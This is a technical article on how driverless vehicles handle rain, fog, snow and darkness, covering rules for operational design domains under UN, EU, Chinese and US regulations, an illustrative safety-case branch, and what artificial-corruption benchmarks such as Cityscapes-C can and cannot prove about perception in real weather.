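| Needless suspensions | Hours of suspended service when conditions were within the limits | Looks good if the operator always suspends too late |
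| Stranded vehicles | Cars that can't continue, per 1,000 hours driven in bad weather | Falls to zero if the fleet never drives in bad weather |
| Time to clear the road | Minutes from the stop until the lane is open again | An average hides the worst cases |

Averages are especially misleading for the time taken to clear the road. If nine cars each block a lane for 5 minutes and a tenth blocks one for 3 hours, the average is 22.5 minutes, so the operator should also report the longest time.

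An operator usually has to accept more needless suspensions to miss fewer exits from the operational design domain. For example, a winter might bring ten flood forecasts, three of which come true, with each flood lasting 7 hours. The figures below are illustrative.

| Policy | Hours suspended | Needless hours | Car-hours in flooded areas | Stranded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend for 12 hours after every forecast | 120 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
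| Suspend one hour after flooding starts | 18 | 0 | 600 | 6 |

The second policy leaves 200 cars on the road for the first hour of each flood, and one car gets stranded per 100 hours of driving in those areas. The first policy prevents six strandings but requires 102 more hours of suspension, or 17 hours per stranding prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a stranding, since a car that blocks an ambulance is much more serious than an empty car in a flooded car park.

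The effect of a suspension also depends on what people do when the taxis stop. If they stay at home, a needless suspension inconveniences them and reduces the operator's revenue. If they drive through the storm instead, some of the risk moves to human drivers, and none of the four measures includes that risk.

Closing individual roads can improve on both policies. If the three floods affect only a tenth of the streets, and the operator can predict which ones, it can close those and keep the service running on the rest. In November 2026 Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service instead. Water was coming out of manholes and flooding was forecast across the city, so Waymo may not have been able to tell which streets would stay dry.

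## Preparing the evidence that regulators ask for

Waymo itself decided when the rain in San Francisco was too heavy for its taxis, but governments decide whether a driverless vehicle may use the road at all. The evidence a developer has to prepare depends on the government. Some officials examine it before a vehicle goes on sale, while others mostly see it after something has gone wrong.

| Rules | Who judges the evidence | When | Status in early December 2026 |
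|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | One country's approval authority, whose approval other countries recognise | Before sale, then through reports on vehicles in use | Not in force before the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Each country, under its own law | Depends on the country | Adopted, but has no effect until a country writes it into its law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An approval authority or its technical service | Before sale, then through reports on vehicles in use | In force, amended in March 2026 |
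| China's GB 44721-2026 | The Chinese government | Before sale | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if a problem appears | Mostly after sale | In force |
| California's permits | The state's motor vehicle department (DMV) | Before driverless cars use public roads | In force |

### The two UN regulations

The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted two closely matching texts on 24 June 2026 because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, which doesn't approve cars before sale. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start putting some or all of the GTR into their own law, or to explain in writing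 why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A United Nations notice (2026) opened a six-month objection period for Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation enters into force when that period ends, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month for the rules to take effect.

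Both texts require a safety case, a system for managing safety within the company, and monitoring after launch. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum that the texts rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly notes that the draft GTR does not prescribe a single performance metric. A manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend its own rain limit and detection distance.

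The general standard in Regulation No. 185, quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), is safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach is preferred. One developer might compare crash rates in rain, while another compares following distances and reaction times.

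Britain plans to use the same standard when its transport secretary decides whether to authorise a self-driving vehicle. Respondents to a government call for evidence listed adapting to driving conditions among the habits of a careful and competent driver, but participants in public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. For example, a careful driver slows down in rain at night, but might not set out at all if the streets are likely to flood.

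### Describing the limits and leaving them

Paragraph 7.3.1.3 of Regulation No. 185 and paragraph 5.3.1.3 of the GTR require the safety case to describe the operational design domain (ODD). The engineering group WMG has proposed that the guidance refer to dependencies between ODD attributes "and their respective values", such as a lower maximum speed in moderate rain (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

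The UN texts distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, such as those at Level 3, from features that don't. A proposed explanation of paragraph 6.1.5.4.1, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives both the same aim after an ODD exit, which is to stop the vehicle in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. Other draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking space as possible stopping places. A developer whose car may stop in its lane during heavy rain would therefore need to explain why stopping there is safe.

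After launch, manufacturers must report when a vehicle needed to reach a minimal risk condition but failed to. In an April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out that the rules don't require a report when the vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a taxi that stops in front of flood water and blocks the only dry lane might not have to be reported. In July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group removed wording about the choice of stopping place from the proposed guidance and left collisions with such stopped vehicles for later work.

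The latest guidance is dated 18 September 2026. The forum was due to consider it in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance adds no new obligations. A manufacturer can use it to work out what evidence an authority may expect, but still has to comply with the regulation.

Some gaps will last longer. In September the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, so authorities have to work out for themselves how to check them. The list for further work also includes the description of the ODD and the recording of what happens after an ODD exit. This work starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has a deadline of January 2029.

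Mutual recognition makes these gaps more important. During drafting, the United Kingdom explained that the expertise requirements apply only to the authority that grants an approval. A country with long, dark winters may therefore have to rely on another authority's judgement of the evidence about snow.

### The European Union's list of weather conditions

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel between fixed hubs or park themselves. A driverless taxi with a fixed service area belongs to the first group. Level 3 lane keeping falls under UN Regulation No. 157 instead.

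The manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, but the vehicle must be able to recognise a list of conditions that includes:

- rain and snow
- fog and mist
- the time of day
- light intensity, including when lamps are on

The system must also check that conditions allow it to start, detect when they no longer do, and anticipate exits from the ODD. When it reaches an ODD boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Once stopped, it may resume only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. In the meantime, an operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

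Under these rules, a badly worded rain limit can have serious consequences. If the ODD ends at 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute, a single minute of heavier rain requires the car to stop. The manufacturer also has to show that the car can predict rain early enough to finish the trip or find somewhere to park.

The regulation makes weather part of the safety argument by defining "operational safety" to include hazards from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight that arise without any system fault. This is close to the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in ISO 21448. The "critical scenarios" include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras, and the vehicle must handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD. A manufacturer that allows driving into low sun therefore can't treat glare as unforeseeable.

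The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, using crash data, the performance of careful and competent drivers and the state of the art where these are available. Risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in "comparable transportation services and situations". That wording supports comparing automated driving in rain with manual driving in rain. However, the same definition refers to the overall level of risk, which a developer could read as an average over all weather.

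An application has to state the ODD, the chosen scenarios, the test tools, the results and their uncertainty. The operating manual has to list environmental limits, such as the regulation's example, "no snow". An engineer would have to define that limit in measurable terms before testing it, because "no snow" doesn't specify whether the car may drive on a cleared road an hour after a snowfall.

Once the vehicle is in use, it must record each emergency operation and minimal risk manoeuvre, with the reason, date, position and time. The required data do not include rainfall or visibility, so an investigator who wants to know how hard it was raining may have to look up the place and time in weather records, which can miss a local shower.

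*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for automated valet parking. It also sets out test scenarios for this use at no more than 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios within the ODD, such as an icy ramp if the manufacturer allows operation on ice. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) covers the regulation as a whole and includes an addendum on the ODD and testing for approval.

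### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4. A Chinese delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle doesn't take over, the system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must meet similar requirements and may also stop in another safe area.

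A lane change in a downpour depends on sensors that cover the sides and rear, where spray from the car's own wheels collects. A developer that has tested only forward detection in rain would have little evidence that the car can reach the roadside safely.

### Self-certification and permits in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and then sell them. If NHTSA later finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, though manufacturers usually recall vehicles themselves. The agency therefore tends to see evidence about weather only after vehicles are on the road. It asked Tesla how far its cameras can see in fog only after a series of crashes, and Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed the loss of a car.

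A manufacturer has to apply in advance for an exemption from a federal standard. NHTSA has asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that allow commercial deployment. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and has proposed 15 chapters, including one on safety cases and one on roadworks but none specifically on weather. Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

It is still undecided whether the GTR will change federal law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported adopting it but raised issues to settle before the United States applies it. The AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, welcomed the GTR's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements.

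States regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles, while NHTSA regulates vehicle design and performance. California uses its authority to issue permits. Its deployment rules, as adopted in 2018, require an applicant to state the ODD, list common conditions in which the vehicle can't operate reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice or wet roads, and describe how the vehicle reacts outside its ODD. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately issues permits for passenger services.

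A permit lets the state act without first proving that a vehicle has a defect, as when the state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. But the limits in a permit can be vague. The Drive Pilot permit, for example, excluded "heavy rain" without giving a rainfall rate.

### A fixed test in the dark

Unlike a safety case, Standard No. 127, the federal rule on automatic emergency braking, sets pass-or-fail track tests. It applies to ordinary new cars as well as automated ones. In one set of tests, a car approaches a pedestrian dummy in darkness, with at most 0.2 lux of ambient light, and passes only if it doesn't touch the dummy. Some runs use low-beam headlights and others high-beam. Anyone with a suitable track can repeat the tests and compare two cars.

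The rule requires a dry road for its pedestrian braking tests and doesn't allow testing during rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. The daylight tests also exclude driving towards the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's heading. These exclusions make results repeatable, but they leave out several of the conditions in which a camera is most likely to fail.

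NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 with a general compliance date of September 2029. The carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025.

### A safety-case branch for moderate rain at night

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Suppose a developer wants approval for a driverless taxi that may drive at up to 60 km/h in moderate rain at night. The quantities in this outline are illustrative.

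**Claim.** In these conditions, the taxi is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver would be.

**Context.** Rain falls at 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the vehicle. The sun is at least 6° below the horizon, and the street may be lit or unlit. The road is wet but has no standing water. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, the taxi needs 43 metres to stop, so the developer requires it to detect pedestrians at 50 metres.

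| Sub-claim | Evidence | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi recognises when rain exceeds the limit | Its readings compared with a calibrated gauge in 100 showers | How many of the heavy showers did it miss? |
| It detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 50 m or more | 300 track runs over 12 rainy nights, with no late detections | Are the runs independent? |
| It stops within 43 m | 40 braking tests on a wet track | Are any streets in the service area more slippery? |
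| It can find a safe place to stop when the rain gets heavier | Simulated exits along every street, and 30 real ones | What if parked cars fill the kerb? |
| Unknown problems are rare enough | 150,000 km in these conditions with a safety driver and no hazardous event | Is a limit of 20 events per million km low enough? |
| The developer will notice new problems | Automatic reports of late detections and sudden braking | How would it learn about pedestrians the taxi never detected? |

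The 300 track runs look like the strongest evidence in the table. If they are independent, they show at 95 per cent confidence that the taxi detects fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians too late. But all the runs on one night share much the same rain, road surface and street lighting. In the worst case they all succeed or fail together, which leaves only 12 independent results. The upper limit on the share of nights with failures is then

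1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22 per cent

The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two figures, because the developer can vary the dummy's position and clothing within a night. More runs on the same nights would add little to it. If each night counts as one result, the developer needs 59 nights without a failure to bring the limit down to 5 per cent.

The developer can also give the assessor the detection distances. If the taxi always detected the dummy at 70 metres or more on the 12 nights, the margin is much larger than if it detected the dummy at 51 metres. The assessor should also check how heavy the rain was each night. If it never exceeded 5 mm/h, there is no track evidence for the claim in the upper half of the permitted range.

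Even good detection results don't show how the system compares with a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a like-for-like human baseline is difficult to create. In this case the developer would need injury and mileage figures for careful drivers in moderate rain at night, and mileage by weather is hard to find.

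Koopman and Widen also warn that overall risk can fall while some of it shifts to other people. Suppose that over a given distance in these conditions, human drivers injure eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, while the taxis injure four of each. Total injuries fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian injuries double, which an assessor who saw only the total would miss.

### Letting developers choose their evidence

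In the taxi example, the developer wrote the claim, chose the human benchmark and decided which tests to submit. Suppose it had also run tests the previous winter and recorded four late detections, then changed the software and left those runs out. The omission might be reasonable, since the old software is no longer in use, or it might hide a weakness that the new software only partly fixed. The assessor can't tell which without a full record of the tests and changes.

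The problem may get worse when several companies contribute to one vehicle. The United Kingdom has examined whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the car, and listed withheld information as one possible difficulty. For example, a supplier might know that its lidar loses range in fine rain but not share the measurements with the carmaker.

Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests miss most of the ODD. With "none" added for rain and snow, the PAS 1883 weather classes give 72 combinations of rain, snow and light. The pedestrian braking tests cover two of them, dry weather by day and dry weather in the dark. Some of the other 70 are rare or nearly impossible, but moderate rain at night is not rare. A manufacturer can also tune a car to a known test, and the car may then brake for the standard dummy but not for a person under an umbrella.

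This is a good argument against relying on fixed tests alone, but it doesn't make the developer's selection of evidence more trustworthy. An authority can help by choosing some test conditions itself, as the EU's valet parking rules allow, because the developer then wouldn't know in advance which combinations of rain, light and clothing to prepare for.

A short series of surprise tests can catch a large exaggeration but can miss a small one. A taxi that fails to detect 30 per cent of pedestrians in time would almost certainly fail at least one of 20 independent runs, but one that fails to detect 5 per cent in time would pass all 20 about 36 per cent of the time. The authority therefore also needs the developer's larger body of evidence. It can make it harder for the developer to report only favourable results by requiring the test plan and pass criteria before the developer's tests begin.

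Reports from vehicles in use provide a later check, especially if they include near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission tested two possible warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A regulator using such a measure would need a separate threshold for rain, because a 35-metre gap at 60 km/h is just enough to stop behind a stationary car on a dry road but 8 metres too short on a wet one.

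## Deciding what a corruption benchmark can prove

A developer that chooses its own evidence may be tempted to include scores from a corruption benchmark because they are so easy to produce. Researchers make such a test set by adding artificial fog, snow, blur or noise to ordinary images or sensor data at several strengths. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the original labels still apply. An engineer can run the whole test overnight without a vehicle or bad weather. An assessor then has to decide how much can be inferred from a good score in artificial fog about a car in real fog.

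### How the scores work

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) created Cityscapes-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They adapted the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's earlier benchmark for image classifiers.

They measure performance P as average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false reports. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is

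mPC = (1 / N_c) Σ_c [(1 / N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)]

where P(c, s) is the AP for corruption c at severity s. With 15 corruptions (N_c) and five severities (N_s), this is the plain average of 75 scores. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and averaged 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of its clean score.

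The relative score can be misleading when clean performance also changes. Michaelis and colleagues retrained the detector on images they had repainted in the textures of random paintings, which makes software rely more on shape.

| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the best relative score, but the one trained on both original and repainted images performs better on clean and corrupted images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mean performance under corruption (mPC) and ask for clean and relative performance to be reported with it.

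Newer benchmarks cover more sensors and video. KITTI-C has 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses three of them (rain, fog and strong sunlight) and averages the results over five severities. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 corruptions at five severities to ten 4.3-second clips of real driving in Michigan, producing 600 corrupted clips.

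### A severity level has no unit

Foggy Cityscapes is unusual because its fog has a physical scale. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, estimated the distance to each point in a photograph from a pair of cameras. They then mixed the colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog:

I = R × t + L × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βℓ)

I is the foggy pixel, R the clear one, L the light scattered by the fog, and ℓ the distance. The extinction coefficient β is the same as in the earlier visibility formula, so it converts directly into a meteorological optical range (MOR). Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN at three fog densities.

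| β (per metre) | MOR | AP | Share of clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

A developer whose operational design domain (ODD) ends at an MOR of 50 metres can't read the answer from this table. If AP kept falling in a straight line from the last two results, it would reach zero at an MOR of about 60 metres, but if it kept falling by the same proportion, the detector would still have 16 per cent of its clean performance at 50 metres. Contrast also changes a lot over that gap, with a dark car 80 metres away keeping 20 per cent of its contrast at an MOR of 150 metres but less than 1 per cent at 50.

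Sakaridis and colleagues generated versions at 100 and 50 metres for their own experiments, but their download page has only the 600, 300 and 150 metre versions and a link to the code. A developer could therefore use the code to produce the missing densities instead of extrapolating.

Extrapolating to thicker fog would be risky even for a model trained on fog. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the five densities and tested it on all of them. Each model performed steadily up to the density it was trained on, then got worse in thicker fog.

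Most benchmarks give the developer even less information. The severities in Aher's clips run from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale with no unit. Aher recorded the settings for each clip, including the density and angle of the rain streaks drawn on the images, so another researcher can recreate it exactly. But streak density is not a rainfall rate, so a developer whose limit is 7.6 mm/h can't tell which of the five rain levels fall inside the ODD.

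### Artificial and real weather compared

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that do well in artificial weather also do well in real weather. The models label every pixel as road, car, person and so on (semantic segmentation), and all were trained on clear Cityscapes images. The real test images came from ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The team used only severity 3 for the artificial corruptions, because it considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

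The table gives the correlation between artificial and real scores across models. The last column gives the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the artificial scores accounts for.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
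| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. One likely reason is that the standard fog corruption lays a cloudy pattern over the whole image regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant cars first. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it is not a natural substitute for night. A developer who used these two corruptions to choose a model for foggy or dark roads would have learned little.

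Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same argument. This conclusion may be reasonable for a laboratory comparing many models, but it is too strong for a safety case. Some of the correlation could arise because better models tend to do better in all weather. A harder test would be whether the score on artificial corruptions predicts performance in real fog any better than the clear-weather score does.

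A correlation also does not show whether the losses are the same size. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear or daytime images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and tested it on other images from the same set. It kept 99 per cent of its performance in rain, 85 per cent in snow and 72 per cent at night, compared with a third on Cityscapes-C. The real weather was often mild, and many of the "rainy" images showed only a wet road.

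Improvements on a corruption benchmark may also shrink in real conditions. Adding repainted images raised the detector's mPC on Cityscapes-C by 41 per cent. When the team did the same with BDD100K, AP rose by only 2.5 per cent in real snow and 4.7 per cent at night. The comparison is rough because the training data and the weather both differed, but it is a reason not to promise a regulator the larger figure.

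Fog added to images with a physically based model can still look unrealistic. Sakaridis and colleagues found that sunny scenes, with their sharp shadows and high contrast, did not look like real foggy scenes after processing. They therefore selected only images with overcast skies and a plausible fog colour, which left 52 of the 500 validation images. Michaelis and colleagues, who call the dataset highly realistic, appear to have used all 500, since their clean score is the same as for ordinary Cityscapes.

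### Why real images need care too

Using photographs of real weather instead of artificial weather removes the rendering problem but introduces others. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Performance fell by up to 62.9 per cent at night.

That is more than twice the 28 per cent loss at night that Michaelis and colleagues measured within BDD100K. The detectors and scoring rules differ, but so do the places and cameras in the two datasets. Mahin and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the change in conditions. Clear-weather images from the same streets and camera as the night images would help separate the effect of darkness from that of changing datasets.

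They also report that detection of buses suffered most from bad weather. Their fog images contain only 23 buses, so missing one more bus lowers a detector's recall for buses by over 4 percentage points. Their night images contain only 22 trucks.

Mahin and colleagues divide a detector's average score on ACDC by its clear-weather score. They call 0.90 or more "highly robust" and less than 0.70 weak. These boundaries help readers to interpret the numbers, but they are not based on an acceptable level of risk. A detector that kept 98 per cent of its clear-weather performance in fog, rain and snow but only 38 per cent at night would average 0.83 over the four conditions, which the scheme counts as "moderately robust".

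Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, sorted two datasets of real winter lidar recordings by the number of points that came from falling snow. Surprisingly, detection of cars improved as the snow got heavier. This happened with all five detectors on one dataset, and the improvement was less steady on the other.

Removing the snow points from the first dataset raised AP by 6.72 per cent on average, so falling snow did harm detection. But the upward trend remained. Yang and Bos traced it to the cars, which returned more lidar points in the heavy-snow recordings and were therefore easier to detect. They suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and reflects laser light in more directions, but they have not yet tested this.

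A developer that simply compared "light" with "heavy" snow could have reported that its lidar performs better in heavy snow. Artificial snow would probably have produced the opposite error, because simulations generally model flakes in the air and ignore snow that settles on objects. To isolate the effect of falling snow, engineers need to compare cars at the same distance with similar numbers of lidar points, or record the same parked car before and during a snowfall.

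### Equal averages and unequal risks

Because mPC is a plain average, it gives fog the same weight as image compression. A detector could therefore rise in the ranking by coping better with compressed images while getting worse in fog. Of the 15 corruptions, 11 are forms of noise, blur or digital distortion, and the other four are snow, frost, fog and brightness. None is rain, darkness or low sun, the conditions behind many of the examples in the earlier sections.

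Even a benchmark made up entirely of weather would need weights. Suppose two detectors miss the following shares of objects. All figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Share of bad-weather driving | Misses, detector A | Misses, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 90% | 6% | 10% |
| Snow | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Fog | 2% | 34% | 20% |

With equal weights for each weather condition, A misses 20 per cent of objects and B misses 14, so B looks better. Weighted by each condition's share of driving, A misses 7.7 per cent and B misses 10.4, so A looks better. If a missed object in fog is 20 times as likely to lead to an injury as one in rain or snow, B looks better again, with a risk score of 18.0 against 20.6. The ranking depends on the weights, and the right weights depend on where and how fast the car will drive, which the makers of a public benchmark can't know.

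Objects should also be weighted by how dangerous it is to miss them. Suppose a test contains 90 cars parked well away from the road and 10 pedestrians in the vehicle's path. A detector that finds all the cars and four of the pedestrians has found 94 per cent of the objects, while one that finds 81 cars and every pedestrian has found 91 per cent. The first detector scores higher but is far more dangerous, because it misses six pedestrians in the vehicle's path.

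### Ten missed frames in a row

A benchmark of separate photographs measures how often a detector misses an object in a single image, but a car usually has many frames in which to detect it. Suppose the detector misses a stopped car in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If the misses are fully correlated because the same glare or droplet affects every frame, the chance is 10 per cent.

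Most real cases lie between the two. The table assumes that the detector's chance of missing a frame depends only on whether it missed the previous one.

| Chance of another miss after a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 90% | 1 in 26 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 10 |

All four detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so a benchmark of single images would give them the same result. At ten frames a second, ten misses in a row last one second, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 22 metres. In the earlier fog test, the car had to detect an obstacle at 80 metres and needed 73 metres to stop. If it misses the obstacle for one second after the 80-metre mark, the car hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h.

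Weather makes long runs of misses more likely. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, treat environmental changes as persistent disturbances rather than isolated events. To measure runs of misses, engineers need corrupted video with every road user labelled. Aher's video clips have no boxes marking the objects. The corruption also has to be realistic over time. A real droplet can stay in place until the wiper removes it, but if software draws new random droplets for every frame, a hidden pedestrian may reappear a tenth of a second later.

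### From the detector to the vehicle

Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by predicting where an object has moved. This helps if the camera loses a car for half a second, but not if it never detected the car. A second sensor may help in both cases. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) cites Kumar and colleagues, who found that dirt, raindrops and fog in camera images seriously weakened perception and pointed to the benefit of adding lidar and radar.

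A camera-only benchmark can make a car with several sensors look worse than it is, or better if the developer assumes that the lidar will work whenever the camera fails. To test the sensors together, the benchmark has to apply the same weather to all of them at the same moment. If the camera image shows fog with an MOR of 100 metres, the lidar data must represent the same fog, and using the same severity number for both does not guarantee this.

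Some recent studies follow the corruption through to the planned path. Fang and colleagues developed a method that adjusts about 0.11 per cent of a driving model's parameters during the drive. They report how much of the damage from severe corruption it undid, on average:

- 36.4 per cent of the added error in the planned path
- 30.0 per cent of the rise in the collision rate
- 9.3 per cent of the loss in an overall driving score

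A developer who quoted only the first figure would give a much more favourable impression than one who quoted only the last. The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a method for adapting to corrupted input did slightly worse than the baseline on path error but had the best collision rate in every kind of weather tested. This is possible because path error is the same whether the path is half a metre too far towards an empty verge or towards a cyclist.

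Fang and colleagues measured collision rates without letting the car react to its own mistakes. For one dataset, they compared the model's plans with a recorded drive that the model did not control, so the test has the same weakness as replaying old recordings through new software. For the other, a simulation carried out the plan, but the other road users did not respond to it. A test in which both the car and the traffic react would be closer to what an assessor needs.

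Adaptation during the drive also complicates the evidence, because after an hour in rain the car is running software that differs slightly from the version the developer tested. Fang and colleagues limit the changes and reject any that make the model worse at predicting the car's recent motion. This check does not directly test for collisions, so a developer would also have to show that the adapted versions remain safe.

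### What cheap tests are good for

These objections apply to using a score as proof of safety. Corruption benchmarks have several more modest uses where their low cost is an advantage.

A corruption benchmark can screen a detector for weaknesses that merit physical testing. The 500 validation images of Cityscapes produce 37,500 corrupted ones, which a detector can process in about half an hour at 20 images a second. If it fails in artificial snow, engineers have a reason to book a winter track. They could not have found the weakness reliably by looking at the images, because Michaelis and colleagues found no simple relationship between how much a corruption alters an image and how much it harms detection. Fog changes almost every pixel but leaves local shapes intact, while one type of noise changes only a few pixels and does great damage.

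Failure on a corruption benchmark suggests a potential triggering condition, but a pass does not show that the system can handle the real condition, because the benchmark may leave out wet roads, umbrellas or snow on car roofs.

**Regression tests.** A fleet that receives new software every month drives through too little heavy rain to check each version on the road. With a corruption benchmark, engineers can compare the old and new versions on identical images. Suppose the old version finds 940 of 1,000 pedestrians in artificial fog and the new one finds 900. The new version misses 60 that the old one found, and finds 20 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good and the cases independent, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons. This result is a useful warning even if the fog is not perfectly realistic, but an improvement in unrealistic fog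 may not carry over to the road.

**Exit monitors.** A benchmark can also show whether a monitor responds as the image gets worse. Aher assigned every clip a sensor health score between 0 and 1 and tested a simple model that estimates the score from the images. The correlation between estimated and assigned scores was only 0.339. The estimates averaged 0.380 for clean clips and 0.283 for corrupted ones, so the model only roughly separated the two. It did well on underexposed images (0.77) but poorly on snow (0.29).

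This test revealed a weak monitor without any driving. But the assigned health scores come from the corruption settings and a fixed weight for each corruption type, not from whether a detector missed anything. Engineers therefore also need to run the car's own detector on the same clips, with labelled objects, and check whether the monitor's alarms coincide with the detector's misses.

### Component evidence under ISO/PAS 8800

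Benchmark scores fit best as evidence about a single software component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that use AI. It has separate parts on metrics and thresholds, tests of AI components, and virtual versus physical testing. ISO describes the document's subject as the risk of undesired behaviour at the vehicle level, so a component's score is only part of the safety argument.

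In the academic literature on safety cases, such results can also count as evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists evaluations of model robustness among the new types of evidence that machine learning components need, alongside assessments of data quality and performance under diverse conditions.

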